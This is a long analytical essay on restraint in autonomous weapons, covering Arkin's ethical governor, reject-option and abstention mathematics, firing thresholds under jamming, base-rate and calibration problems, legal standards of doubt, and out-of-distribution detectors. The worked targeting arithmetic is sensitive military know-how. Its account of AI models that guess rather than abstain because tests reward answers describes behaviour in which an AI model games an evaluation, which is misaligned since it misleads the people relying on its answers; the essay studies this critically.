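The governor can be no more accurate than the software that supplies its facts. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the difficult judgment, such as whether a man without a uniform is a civilian, comes before any coded rule applies. If the software wrongly classifies him as a fighter, the governor does not apply the prohibition on attacking civilians. The governor requires a minimum certainty, which people set before the mission, but a wrong classification with high enough certainty passes that check.

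Arkin answers that machines will eventually classify better than people do in battle. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article based on his 2009 book, he expects them to have better sensors and to combine more information. They would also have no fear or anger, and a robot that does not need to protect itself can wait when it is unsure. He claims only that robots could behave better than soldiers, whose misconduct he documents at length, not that they would be perfect. But he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

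That is a forecast about perception, and if it is wrong, it doesn't answer Spiegel's objection. Still, the objection is much weaker for some rules than for others. Hospitals, cemeteries and the edges of a kill zone don't move, so a drone with a good map and reliable positioning can follow rules about them without determining anyone's status. A governor that did only this could prevent some serious mistakes. The later and simpler MinAI proposal likewise concentrates on plainly protected people and places.

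### Turning the law into formulas

Someone also has to turn legal language into logic. Arkin and colleagues thought ordinary predicate logic would be enough, because the law of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly what they require and forbid. Schieman (2022) thinks this view greatly underestimates what following a law involves (*LAWS and the Law*).

One of his reasons is that laws range from prescribing a precise act in a precise situation to imposing a duty as abstract as treating people with respect. Another is that important words have no fixed meaning. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air, and what that requires depends almost entirely on how one interprets "reasonable".

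Schieman also argues that nobody can apply most laws one at a time. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously", which lawyers have generally read as a ban on assassination, but the sentence alone doesn't make that clear. Laws and orders can also conflict. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical vehicles so that the wounded can receive care. But in counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be giving such care, partly because the enemy also used unmarked vehicles to recover weapons.

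The prototype's rules support Schieman. The written description of the cultural-property rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but its formula forbids attacks on any target *near* a cultural landmark. To turn the description into the formula, somebody had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark, that soldiers standing among the graves share the graves' protection, and how close a target must be for the rule to apply. The hospital rule, by contrast, blocks a blast that would damage the hospital but not an attack on a convoy close by. So the drone searched for a release point that would spare the hospital, but not for one that would spare the cemetery. Each rule may be sensible, but neither follows from the legal text alone.

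Arkin accepts much of this. In a chapter for the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA 2017), he wrote that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their conditions are imprecise and that they often conflict in particular situations. With the governor, people interpret the rules beforehand. One person writes the mission's rules, another translates them into code, and both take responsibility. This is reasonable for situations they foresee, but the resulting formulas apply in the same way to situations they didn't foresee.

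An alternative would be to drop the formulas, train a machine on examples of lawful attacks, and judge it only by whether its behaviour complies with the law. Schieman has some sympathy for this idea, but he worries that the machine would learn something that closely resembles the ban on targeting civilians instead of the ban itself, and that nobody could be confident which it had learned. He also doubts that learned systems could cope with cases unlike their training examples.

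He was writing around the time of ChatGPT's release, and AI models have since become much better at handling unfamiliar problems. His worry about checking what a machine has learned has held up better. It is also a reason to favour the governor, because an engineer can read a formula and see exactly which rule the robot will apply, even if the rule is wrong.

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler make a more abstract argument, aimed at proposals such as Arkin's. They describe a robot guarding an engineer who has written the software for a railway switch. The robot should keep her in custody if the code could ever deliberately send a train towards workers on the track, and release her otherwise. The robot can read all the code, and there is always a right answer, but they prove that no program can find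 that answer in every case.

The proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program A could always answer correctly. A programmer could then write a program B that takes another program, uses A to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input, and does the opposite. When B is given its own code, it stops exactly when A predicts that it won't. A is therefore wrong about B, so no such A can exist.

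The proof is sound, but it is not a serious obstacle for the governor. Englert and colleagues call the situation artificial, and a weapon does not need to settle every question about every program. It can hold fire if it has not reached an answer in time. It would then miss some attacks it should have made, which is the kind of mistake Arkin prefers.

### Too much blocking, too few suggestions

Musandu fears that the governor could become a "choke" that stops a wide range of legitimate attacks and makes the weapon useless to an army. Armies try to observe, decide and act faster than their enemies, and he argues that a bottleneck in an autonomous weapon would work against this. He also objects that the governor does not learn and depends on people to adjust it.

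Arkin's team intended the bottleneck because they wanted every attack to be checked a second time. The logical checks should take a computer very little time, although the search for a release point could take longer. A short delay might be fatal when a missile is approaching a ship, but it hardly matters when a drone is following a convoy. Musandu is right that the governor would prevent many legitimate attacks, since it rules out every optional one. Whether that makes the weapon useless depends on how many obligations its commander writes. Arkin and colleagues deliberately rule out learning during a mission so that the operator knows beforehand which rules the robot will follow.

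Dennis and Fisher identify a limitation that matters more for restraint. The governor, like most of the ethical reasoning systems they reviewed, mainly reacts to plans that other software proposes. It can change the weapon and the release point, and it can notify the planner when it blocks an attack, but it does not suggest alternatives. In the convoy scenario, the drone could have followed the vehicles until they were away from the hospital and the taxi. Nothing prompted this alternative, because the governor had already found an acceptable way to drop the bomb.

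Researchers in Bristol later gave small humanoid robots an ethical layer that predicts the consequences of several actions and can favour one that the ordinary controller would not have chosen. A similar layer in a weapon could at least include waiting among the options, but it would still need a criterion for preferring to wait when firing was also acceptable.

### From blocking attacks to scoring weapons

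Arkin has since used the governor's design outside war, in a small robot that watches conversations between people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their carers. It uses words or gestures to intervene when the relationship seems to be going wrong. In the same UNODA chapter, he describes related work at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where an underwater robot had to complete a search without entering forbidden areas. He wrote in 2017 that such technology was probably "a decade or two away" from use in battle.

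More recently, Arkin has worked on testing weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a scoring method that he, Wagner and colleagues are developing with the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin and with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They plan to run a weapon through many simulated variations of a mission and score it by combining how ethically difficult the mission is, what the weapon's design makes it capable of, and how it behaves in the simulation. The example is again the convoy between the hospital, the apartments and the taxi.

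The weapon receives a score on each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. On responsibility, for instance, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. Optional letters record abilities beyond what the law requires. An A stands for double intention, and a weapon might get one for taking extra steps to spare the taxi.

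Unlike the original governor, this scheme includes reasons not to take a lawful shot. Arkin and colleagues write that an attacker may abandon a legal attack because it would be dishonourable. They also mention child soldiers, whom a soldier may lawfully shoot in self-defence but might try to spare. Another of their examples is legal killings that turn the population against the army for a generation.

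Forbearance requires reasons of this kind. The scheme gives a weapon credit for considering them, but it gives the weapon no procedure for weighing them against the value of the target. The letter D, for example, covers reasoning about context that helps "the warfighter" with difficult choices, which suggests that a person would still make those choices.

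## Holding fire when the target is uncertain

Arkin's governor holds fire if its confidence in identifying the target is below a threshold, which his team left people to set. Engineers have studied how to set such thresholds for more than fifty years, usually for peaceful tasks such as diagnosing disease. The same mathematics applies to a drone that can't distinguish a rifle from a broom.

### The reject option

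A classifier is software that assigns each input to a category, such as "combatant" or "civilian". An ordinary classifier always picks a category. One with a reject option may decline to pick, and then a person takes over the case, the machine collects more data, or nothing happens.

The standard rule for when to decline comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs c, which is less than a half. Let p be the probability that the person is a combatant. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule, the classifier should

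- answer "combatant" if p is above 1 − c,
- answer "civilian" if p is below c,
- decline if p is anywhere in between.

If c is 0.2, the classifier answers only when its answer has a more than 80% chance of being correct. At p = 0.7, it declines, because answering "combatant" would have an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for declining. The classifier does not need an exact estimate of p, because any value above 0.8 leads to the same answer.

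Chow assumed that the machine has the true probabilities, which real classifiers can only estimate. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers found that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. A weapon would need separate thresholds even if its estimates were accurate, since killing a civilian is much worse than sparing a combatant.

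Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. Researchers in this field measure coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduces coverage. It also reduces risk if the system's confidence is a decent guide to whether it is right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why neither measure is enough alone. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might match it if it answered only the 5% it was surest about. Similarly, a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its drone almost never kills civilians, even if that is only because it almost never fires.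 A buyer would therefore need to compare drones at the same coverage.

### Firing, holding or asking

With deferral, a person decides the cases that the machine declines. Suppose a drone can fire, hold fire or ask its operator, and p is the probability that the target is lawful. The penalty is 100 for killing someone who is not a lawful target, 5 for holding fire on a lawful target and 1 for asking, mostly because asking takes time. For now, assume that the operator always answers correctly.

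Firing has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), holding has an expected loss of 5 × p, and asking has a loss of 1. The drone should therefore fire when p is above 0.99, hold when p is below 0.20, and ask when p is between 0.20 and 0.99.

| p | Cost of firing | Cost of holding | Cost of asking | Best choice | Best choice if the drone cannot ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | hold | hold |
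| 0.60 | 40 | 3 | 1 | ask | hold |
| 0.97 | 3 | 4.85 | 1 | ask | fire |
| 0.995 | 0.5 | 4.975 | 1 | fire | fire |

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose the operator approves every lawful target but also one in ten of the unlawful ones. The expected loss from asking becomes 1 + 10 × (1 − p), and asking is best only when p is between about 0.73 and 0.989. Below 0.73 the drone should hold fire, because too many of the people it would ask about are civilians and the operator would approve strikes on some of them.

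Deferring to a human operator helps when the operator has information that the machine lacks, but if the operator sees only the same blurred picture, asking takes time and adds little. Some systems therefore learn when to defer by estimating both the machine's uncertainty and whether the operator is likely to do better on the particular case.

### When the link is jammed

Now suppose that the enemy jams the radio. The drone can only fire or hold, and firing is cheaper when

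100 × (1 − p) < 5 × p

which is true when p is above about 0.952. At p = 0.97, a drone with a working link would have asked its operator. Without the link it fires, although it has learned nothing new about the target. Between 0.20 and 0.952 the loss of contact turns a question into a decision to hold, which is less worrying.

Changing the penalties does not solve the problem. Let W be the penalty for a wrongful killing, M the penalty for a missed target and A the penalty for asking a reliable operator. The firing threshold is 1 − A/W with a link and W/(W + M) without one. The threshold without a link is lower whenever asking would have been the best choice at some value of p. For example, raising W from 100 to 495 lifts the threshold without a link to 0.99, but it also lifts the one with a link to about 0.998.

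To prevent this, designers have to add a rule that the cost comparison cannot override. They could set a fixed threshold, so that the drone never fires when its confidence is below 0.99, whether or not it can ask. A stricter rule would make it hold fire whenever it has no link.

In 100 encounters at p = 0.97, a drone that always fired would kill about three people who were not lawful targets, and one that always held fire would let about 97 lawful targets go. By the designers' own figures, firing has the better expected outcome. If they still want the drone to hold fire, they must think either that the figures are wrong or that some risks of killing a civilian are unacceptable whatever the military gain.

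Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, leans towards the second view. She would let a drone navigate on beliefs that are merely probable, but would require knowledge before it used lethal force. In one of her examples, a drone normally identifies targets by combining information from its own camera, a human operator and other intelligence sources. If jamming leaves it with only the camera, she thinks it may have to withdraw.

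Her example also shows that losing the link can reduce p itself, because the drone no longer receives confirmation from elsewhere. A well-designed drone would account for this and might hold fire without any special rule. But if the 0.97 came entirely from its own camera, jamming would not change the estimate.

Militaries can object that if a drone holds fire whenever its link fails, the enemy could disarm it with a jammer. Resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. The fixed threshold is less vulnerable to this objection, since the drone can still attack the clearest targets. It seems the least a designer should accept, because without it, jamming would lower the standard of proof for killing someone.

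### Whether 0.99 means 99%

All of this arithmetic assumes that p is accurate. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the people it scores at 0.97, 97% really are lawful targets. In symbols, for every confidence level s,

P(correct | stated confidence = s) = s

Software can be well calibrated without being able to tell combatants from civilians. If one person in a hundred in a village is a combatant, software that gives everyone a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying combatants. A drone relying on those scores would never fire, so the software would also do no harm.

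Overconfidence is the more dangerous fault. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that language models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. Human targeting organisations can do the same. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017, which found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths apparently occurred because flawed or outdated intelligence led the coalition to mistake civilians for combatants.

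Checking a threshold as high as 0.99 takes a lot of testing. A drone with a 2% error rate would still identify 100 targets in a row correctly about 13% of the time. Engineers would need about 300 consecutive successes to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, and the test conditions would have to resemble those where the drone will fight. Confidence scores can also be badly wrong on inputs unlike anything in the tests.

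### One combatant per hundred people

A classifier can pass its tests, keep the same error rates in use, and still be wrong about half of the people it flags as combatants. Suppose it recognises 99% of combatants and wrongly flags only 1% of civilians. If a drone uses it to assess everyone in an area with 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants, it will flag about 99 combatants and 99 civilians.

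The classifier flags 99 of the 100 combatants and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so only half of the 198 people it flags are combatants.

The same result is easier to adjust when expressed as odds. Before identification, the odds that a person is a combatant are 1 to 99. The classifier flags combatants at 99 times the rate it flags civilians, so a positive identification multiplies the odds by 99, giving 1 to 1, or p = 0.5. In a trench where 99 people in 100 are combatants, the same identification gives odds of 9,801 to 1.

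This is also a calibration problem. If engineers calibrated the classifier on images in which half the people were combatants, it would correctly assign a confidence of 0.99 to a positive identification. In the village it would still assign 0.99, but only half of its positive identifications would be correct.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a similar point with a rifle, which may rarely jam in a laboratory but often jam in a sandy desert. The essay concludes that reliability depends on who uses a weapon and where. That is right, but the classifier's problem is harder to notice than a jammed rifle, because the drone appears to be working normally and people may never find out which of the dead were combatants.

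A second look would help if its errors were independent of the first look's. Two positive identifications would then raise p from 0.01 to 0.99. But a mop that resembles a rifle in one video frame will probably resemble one in the next. To reach 0.99 in the village with a single look, the classifier would have to mistake only about one civilian in 10,000 for a combatant and still recognise 99% of combatants.

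### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods are attractive because their guarantee holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated. Engineers collect labelled images that weren't used in training and record the score the classifier gives each image's correct label. They then choose a cut-off that about 99% of those scores reach, with a small correction for the number of images. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score reaches the cut-off.

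That list will contain the correct label at least 99% of the time on average, as long as the new images come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Sometimes the list will be "combatant" alone, and sometimes it will contain both labels. A cautious drone would fire only in the first case. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that researchers have already used conformal thresholds to make language models abstain.

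A commander cares about errors among the people the drone shoots, but the guarantee covers everyone it classifies. Among 10,000 villagers, the software could leave the correct label off 100 lists and still meet the guarantee. If those 100 people were all civilians listed only as "combatant", and the software labelled all 100 real combatants correctly, half of the drone's shots would be at civilians.

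Engineers can instead set a separate cut-off for civilians, so that the guarantee holds for civilians as a group. But a 1% error rate among 9,900 civilians still allows 99 of them to be misidentified. To solve this, engineers would have to set a far lower error rate for civilians, and the software would then probably return both labels for many of the combatants.

### How much doubt the law allows

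The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to consider a person a civilian "in case of doubt". It has a similar rule for houses, schools and places of worship. Taken literally, these rules would prevent most attacks, because there is nearly always some doubt. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of Articles of War posts about a change to the US military's law-of-war manual, Schmitt says the Protocol's drafters never intended that.

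The earlier US manual said there was no legal presumption of civilian status. The 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. It also said that commanders may attack despite "some doubt" if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target.

Neither the treaty nor the manual specifies how much doubt is too much. Arthur van Coller reports in another post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series that critics of the change objected to this omission. One of them, Brian Cox, thought it inconceivable to tell a commander to presume a target is a civilian without being able to say how much certainty would overcome the presumption.

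States have worded the standard for how certain an attacker must be in different ways. The British manual refers to "substantial doubt", rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty", and the United States has required "near certainty" for some counterterrorism strikes. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (Articles of War, 2025) finds general agreement that attackers do not need absolute conviction, but little agreement beyond that.

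An officer can work with a phrase such as "reasonable certainty", but a drone's software needs a number or a procedure for producing one. Schmitt thinks a single number would oversimplify the law. In his view, attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would harm more civilians. He says experienced soldiers usually make this assessment intuitively.

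Schmitt's approach is close to the cost comparison above, and a programmer could imitate it by changing the cost of a missed target. For a drone without a link, raising that cost from 5 to 50 lowers the firing threshold from 0.952 to 0.67, and raising it to 400 lowers the threshold to 0.20. At 0.20, the drone could fire as programmed on someone who was probably a civilian.

Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, objects to balancing for this reason. He argues that balancing fails to account for the moral difference between killing and letting die, and would allow soldiers to kill people who were "almost certainly civilians". He would require a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however valuable the target. Above that minimum, the certainty required would rise with the harm a mistake would cause.

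Schmitt would presumably reject a threshold of 0.20 too. He says that attackers must affirmatively conclude that the target is a military objective, and that proceeding must be reasonable. But these requirements are separate from the balancing. A machine that only weighed the consequences of firing against those of holding fire would not have them unless someone added them, as with the fixed threshold for a jammed drone.

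Philosophers also disagree about where the minimum should be. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies to Haque that the standard should be the preponderance of the evidence, meaning the target must be more likely than not to be a combatant. The village drone would narrowly fail even that test, since its positive identifications are right only half the time.

Haque also argues that soldiers must either take the risks needed to reach the required certainty or hold fire. A drone has no life to lose, so it could fly closer for a better view. Its owner may not want to lose an expensive machine, but that is a much weaker reason to fire early than a soldier's fear of being killed.

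*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* suggests a "conservative targeting program" for civil wars, where fighters wear no uniform. The program would treat everyone as a civilian until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. It would check whether people were armed and, if so, whether they were pointing their weapons at friendly troops or protected people.

This is a good answer to the base-rate problem, because most people who aim rifles at soldiers are lawful targets, even in a village where most people are not. But the drone would miss many fighters. The article acknowledges that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by phone and people who lay roadside bombs may all be lawful targets but hard for software to recognise.

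A military can later change the threshold it chose on every drone that runs the software. Lawyers and other specialists could object to a lower threshold if the military still employs them in positions where commanders listen to them. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) accuses the Defense Department of removing senior military lawyers and abolishing teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians.

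### Whether AI models obey a threshold

Engineers usually apply an image classifier's threshold outside the model, with a line of code that compares the score with 0.99. A weapon built around a language model, or a model that handles both images and text, might instead receive the threshold as an instruction in words. Recent experiments with text questions suggest it would be a mistake to set the threshold this way.

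Moon tested twelve versions of four small open language models on short factual questions. The instructions stated a threshold and told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below it. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points.

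The invitation to abstain changed the models' decisions, but the threshold had almost no effect. Without the extra line, raising the threshold even made them abstain slightly less. In one version, the models made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

Moon tested whether the models did poorly because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, such as 85%, and asked whether to give the answer under a stated threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule.

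These models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than the best current ones. Larger models respond to a stated threshold, but not well enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the scoring rule that Moon used, tested four frontier models. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

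Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to testing. If a test counts only correct answers, a model can gain points by guessing but not by abstaining, so developers who optimise for the test produce models that guess. A military that scored drones by the number of enemy vehicles they hit, without penalising wrong targets, would create the same incentive.

Training a model to solve problems better does not necessarily make it better at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions that the models should not have answered definitively. Some had false premises, and others left out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine.

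Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the models they came from. They often invented the missing information and gave a firm answer even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the figures may not hold for current systems. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not abstain.

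A clear instruction can make a model abstain much more often. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered all 100 questions in a test that gave it no supporting evidence. When told to abstain in such cases, it abstained on all 100. With a separate software gate in place of the instruction, it abstained on 98. But abstaining was the right response to every question, so a program that always abstained would have scored perfectly, just as a drone that never fires would pass an equivalent test of holding fire.

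Zhang and colleagues compared models trained to abstain with ordinary models whose answers a separate program withheld when confidence was low. The comparison used three language models and three sets of factual questions. They trained the ordinary models only to be accurate and added the confidence threshold afterwards. When answering the same share of questions, the ordinary models with the threshold had an average risk 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than models trained to abstain by three different methods.

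The external threshold was also easier to adjust. One of the trained models hardly changed its coverage even when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that changing the reward gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Even so, a commander who wants a drone to be more careful near a town can raise an external threshold at once, whereas retraining takes time and requires new tests.

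Raising an external confidence threshold will never make the system act more often, but the confidence scores may not match how often the system is right. When Moon calibrated scores on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, an external threshold of 0.75 did worse than inviting the models to abstain. Calibrating a drone's classifier in one war and using it in another would be a similar mistake.

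### A target the drone is sure about

Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). When Scharre was in Afghanistan, a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team held fire, although an autonomous weapon might have been able to target her lawfully.

A rule of holding fire when uncertain would protect the girl only while the drone was unsure what she was doing. The drone might mistake the radio for a toy or fail to connect her walk with the team's position.

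With an operator added, the drone would still assess whether she is a lawful target, and she may be one. The comparison always treats sparing a lawful target as a mistake with a penalty of 5. At p = 1, firing carries no penalty, so the drone fires.

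## Holding fire when the situation is unfamiliar

A classifier's confidence scores are least reliable on out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the data used to train and test it. A weapon could carry a second piece of software, an out-of-distribution detector, that makes the weapon hold fire when it finds such an input. This is a form of abstention that does not depend on the classifier's confidence scores.

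### Confident about something new

Suppose engineers train a drone's classifier on pictures of tanks, trucks and buses, and the drone then flies over a combine harvester. The classifier gives each category a raw score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. No percentage is set aside for "none of these". The harvester has tracks and a long pipe for unloading grain, so the raw scores might be 7 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The confidence in "tank" is then

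e⁷ / (e⁷ + e² + e¹) ≈ 0.99

Of the classifier's three categories, "tank" is the best match. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the aeroplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs.

A neural network's confidence can rise as inputs become less like its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network almost always gives high-confidence answers far from that data. Such a network applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. Far enough out in any direction, a single function applies, and the gap between the highest raw score and the next usually keeps widening.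 With two categories, a gap of 1 gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

Pixels have a limited range of brightness, so a camera cannot supply inputs that are infinitely far from the training data. For images, Hein and colleagues found that a training method lowered confidence far from the data without hurting accuracy on the original task. That would help with static or a blinded lens. It would help less with the harvester, because it looks so much like a tank.

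In a covariate shift, the right label is on the classifier's list but the picture has changed, as when a tank stands in snow and all the training tanks stood in sunshine. The harvester is a semantic shift, because no label on the list is right. Covariate shifts can be small. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), which used radar images of ten types of military target, notes that viewing the targets from a higher angle shortens their shadows, which may be enough to move the images away from the training data.

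### How detectors score unfamiliarity

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The main families of detector differ in how they compute the score.

The simplest detectors treat an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest confidence score is low. This check takes almost no effort to add, but it would treat the harvester as familiar because the classifier's confidence was 99%.

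Others measure distance. Before it picks a label, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features. Engineers find the centre of each category's features in the training data, and the detector measures how far a new image lies from the nearest centre. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the new image's features, μ is the centre of a category, and Σ describes how widely the training images spread around it. If the only feature were length, and the training tanks averaged 7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5, a 9-metre vehicle would be four standard deviations away, and D² would be 16. A 7-metre harvester would be at distance zero.

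A third family of detectors relies on disagreement among models. Engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose three of five networks classify the harvester as a tank with 99% confidence, and the other two classify it as a truck with 99% confidence. Their average confidence in "tank" is about 60%. All five might also have 60% confidence in "tank" for a real tank half hidden by trees. The averages match, but the networks disagree only about the harvester, so the detector flags only the harvester.

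### What the detectors miss

Researchers often compare detectors by setting the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass and the other 5% raise false alarms, then counting how many unfamiliar images also pass. *AOE* (2026) reports this figure for the output-confidence method. With a classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the method missed 48% of unfamiliar images that resembled the training images and 32% of those that were very different. With a hundred categories, it missed 55% and 59% respectively.

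Newer methods do far better on very different images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector built on a model that learns from images and text together:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 categories of photo) | NINCO, a set of look-alikes | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 18.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | CIFAR-10 (ten other categories) | 60.1% |
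| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 0% |

A drone is much more likely to encounter a harvester than a handwritten digit, so the look-alike rows are the relevant ones for a weapon.

Measuring an image's distance from the training data does not reliably help. *CORE* (2026) reports how often each method gives a random unfamiliar image a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, output confidence averaged 78.2% over eight test sets. Comparing each image with its nearest training examples averaged 81.5%, but the Mahalanobis distance averaged 66.3%. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 55.8%.

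Changes that improve detection of some unfamiliar inputs often worsen it for others. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a modified confidence score did much better than plain output confidence on very different images but consistently worse on a hard set of look-alikes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. An army that picked its detector from a published ranking could easily end up with the wrong one for the conditions it faces.

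### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues think these failures have a common cause that better scoring will not remove. A distance method measures whether an image produces unusual features, and a confidence method measures whether the classifier scores several labels about equally. Neither measures whether the image comes from outside the training distribution.

They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis method scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar images, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for cats and dogs were similar.

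Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lay in the features themselves by training a separate program on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even with these examples, and with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, the program still had an error of more than 5% on a hard set of photographs, which no distance method using those features could have removed.

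Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, the confidence methods missed on average more than 60% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. They also gave low confidence to photographs that contained several objects, even though these came from the same collection as the training images.

The usual remedies help only partly. As the networks in an ensemble train on more familiar data, their outputs differ less, even on things absent from that data. Engineers can also add an "other" category and train it on sample anomalies. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the categories it had learned. Another method, training the network to give uncertain predictions for sample anomalies, cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by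 over 10% in their test.

Their argument explains the misses on look-alikes very well. It is a weaker objection to using a detector only as an additional reason to hold fire. A detector that stops four out of ten attacks on harvesters is better than none, if the false alarms are tolerable and nobody relaxes another precaution because the detector is there.

An unfamiliarity score also measures how little an image resembles the training data, while a commander mainly cares whether the label is wrong. After the first snowfall, every image may be unfamiliar even though the classifier still recognises tanks well, and a drone that held fire all winter for that reason would be useless. Li and colleagues advise engineers to decide whether a system should cope with a change or flag it. A weapon needs to cope with snow and flag harvesters, and a single unfamiliarity score does not distinguish between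 them.

### A thousand encounters

Suppose a drone has 1,000 encounters, and in 10 of them it meets something its classifier cannot handle. Its detector catches 90% of these anomalies and raises a false alarm in 5% of the ordinary encounters.

The detector catches 9 of the 10 anomalies but also flags about 49 of the 990 ordinary encounters. The drone therefore holds fire about 58 times, 9 of them in response to real anomalies.

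That is a good detector by benchmark standards. At the average miss rate Li and colleagues found for confidence methods, it would catch fewer than four of the ten anomalies and still raise about 49 false alarms.

Even with the good detector, only about 15% of alarms are genuine, and an operator who looks into them will soon notice. If he starts overriding nine alarms in ten without looking, he will override about eight of the nine genuine alarms that the detector raises for every ten anomalies. The detector misses the tenth anomaly, so the drone will be free to fire in about nine of the ten, which is hardly better than having no detector.

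Engineers could set a stricter test for raising an alarm. If the detector then caught half the anomalies and had a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would raise only about ten alarms, and half would be genuine. Operators would probably take those seriously, but the detector would miss five anomalies. It may be better to keep the sensitive setting and have the drone check each alarm itself. If it can circle for another minute and look again from a different side, the 49 false alarms don't have to interrupt anyone.

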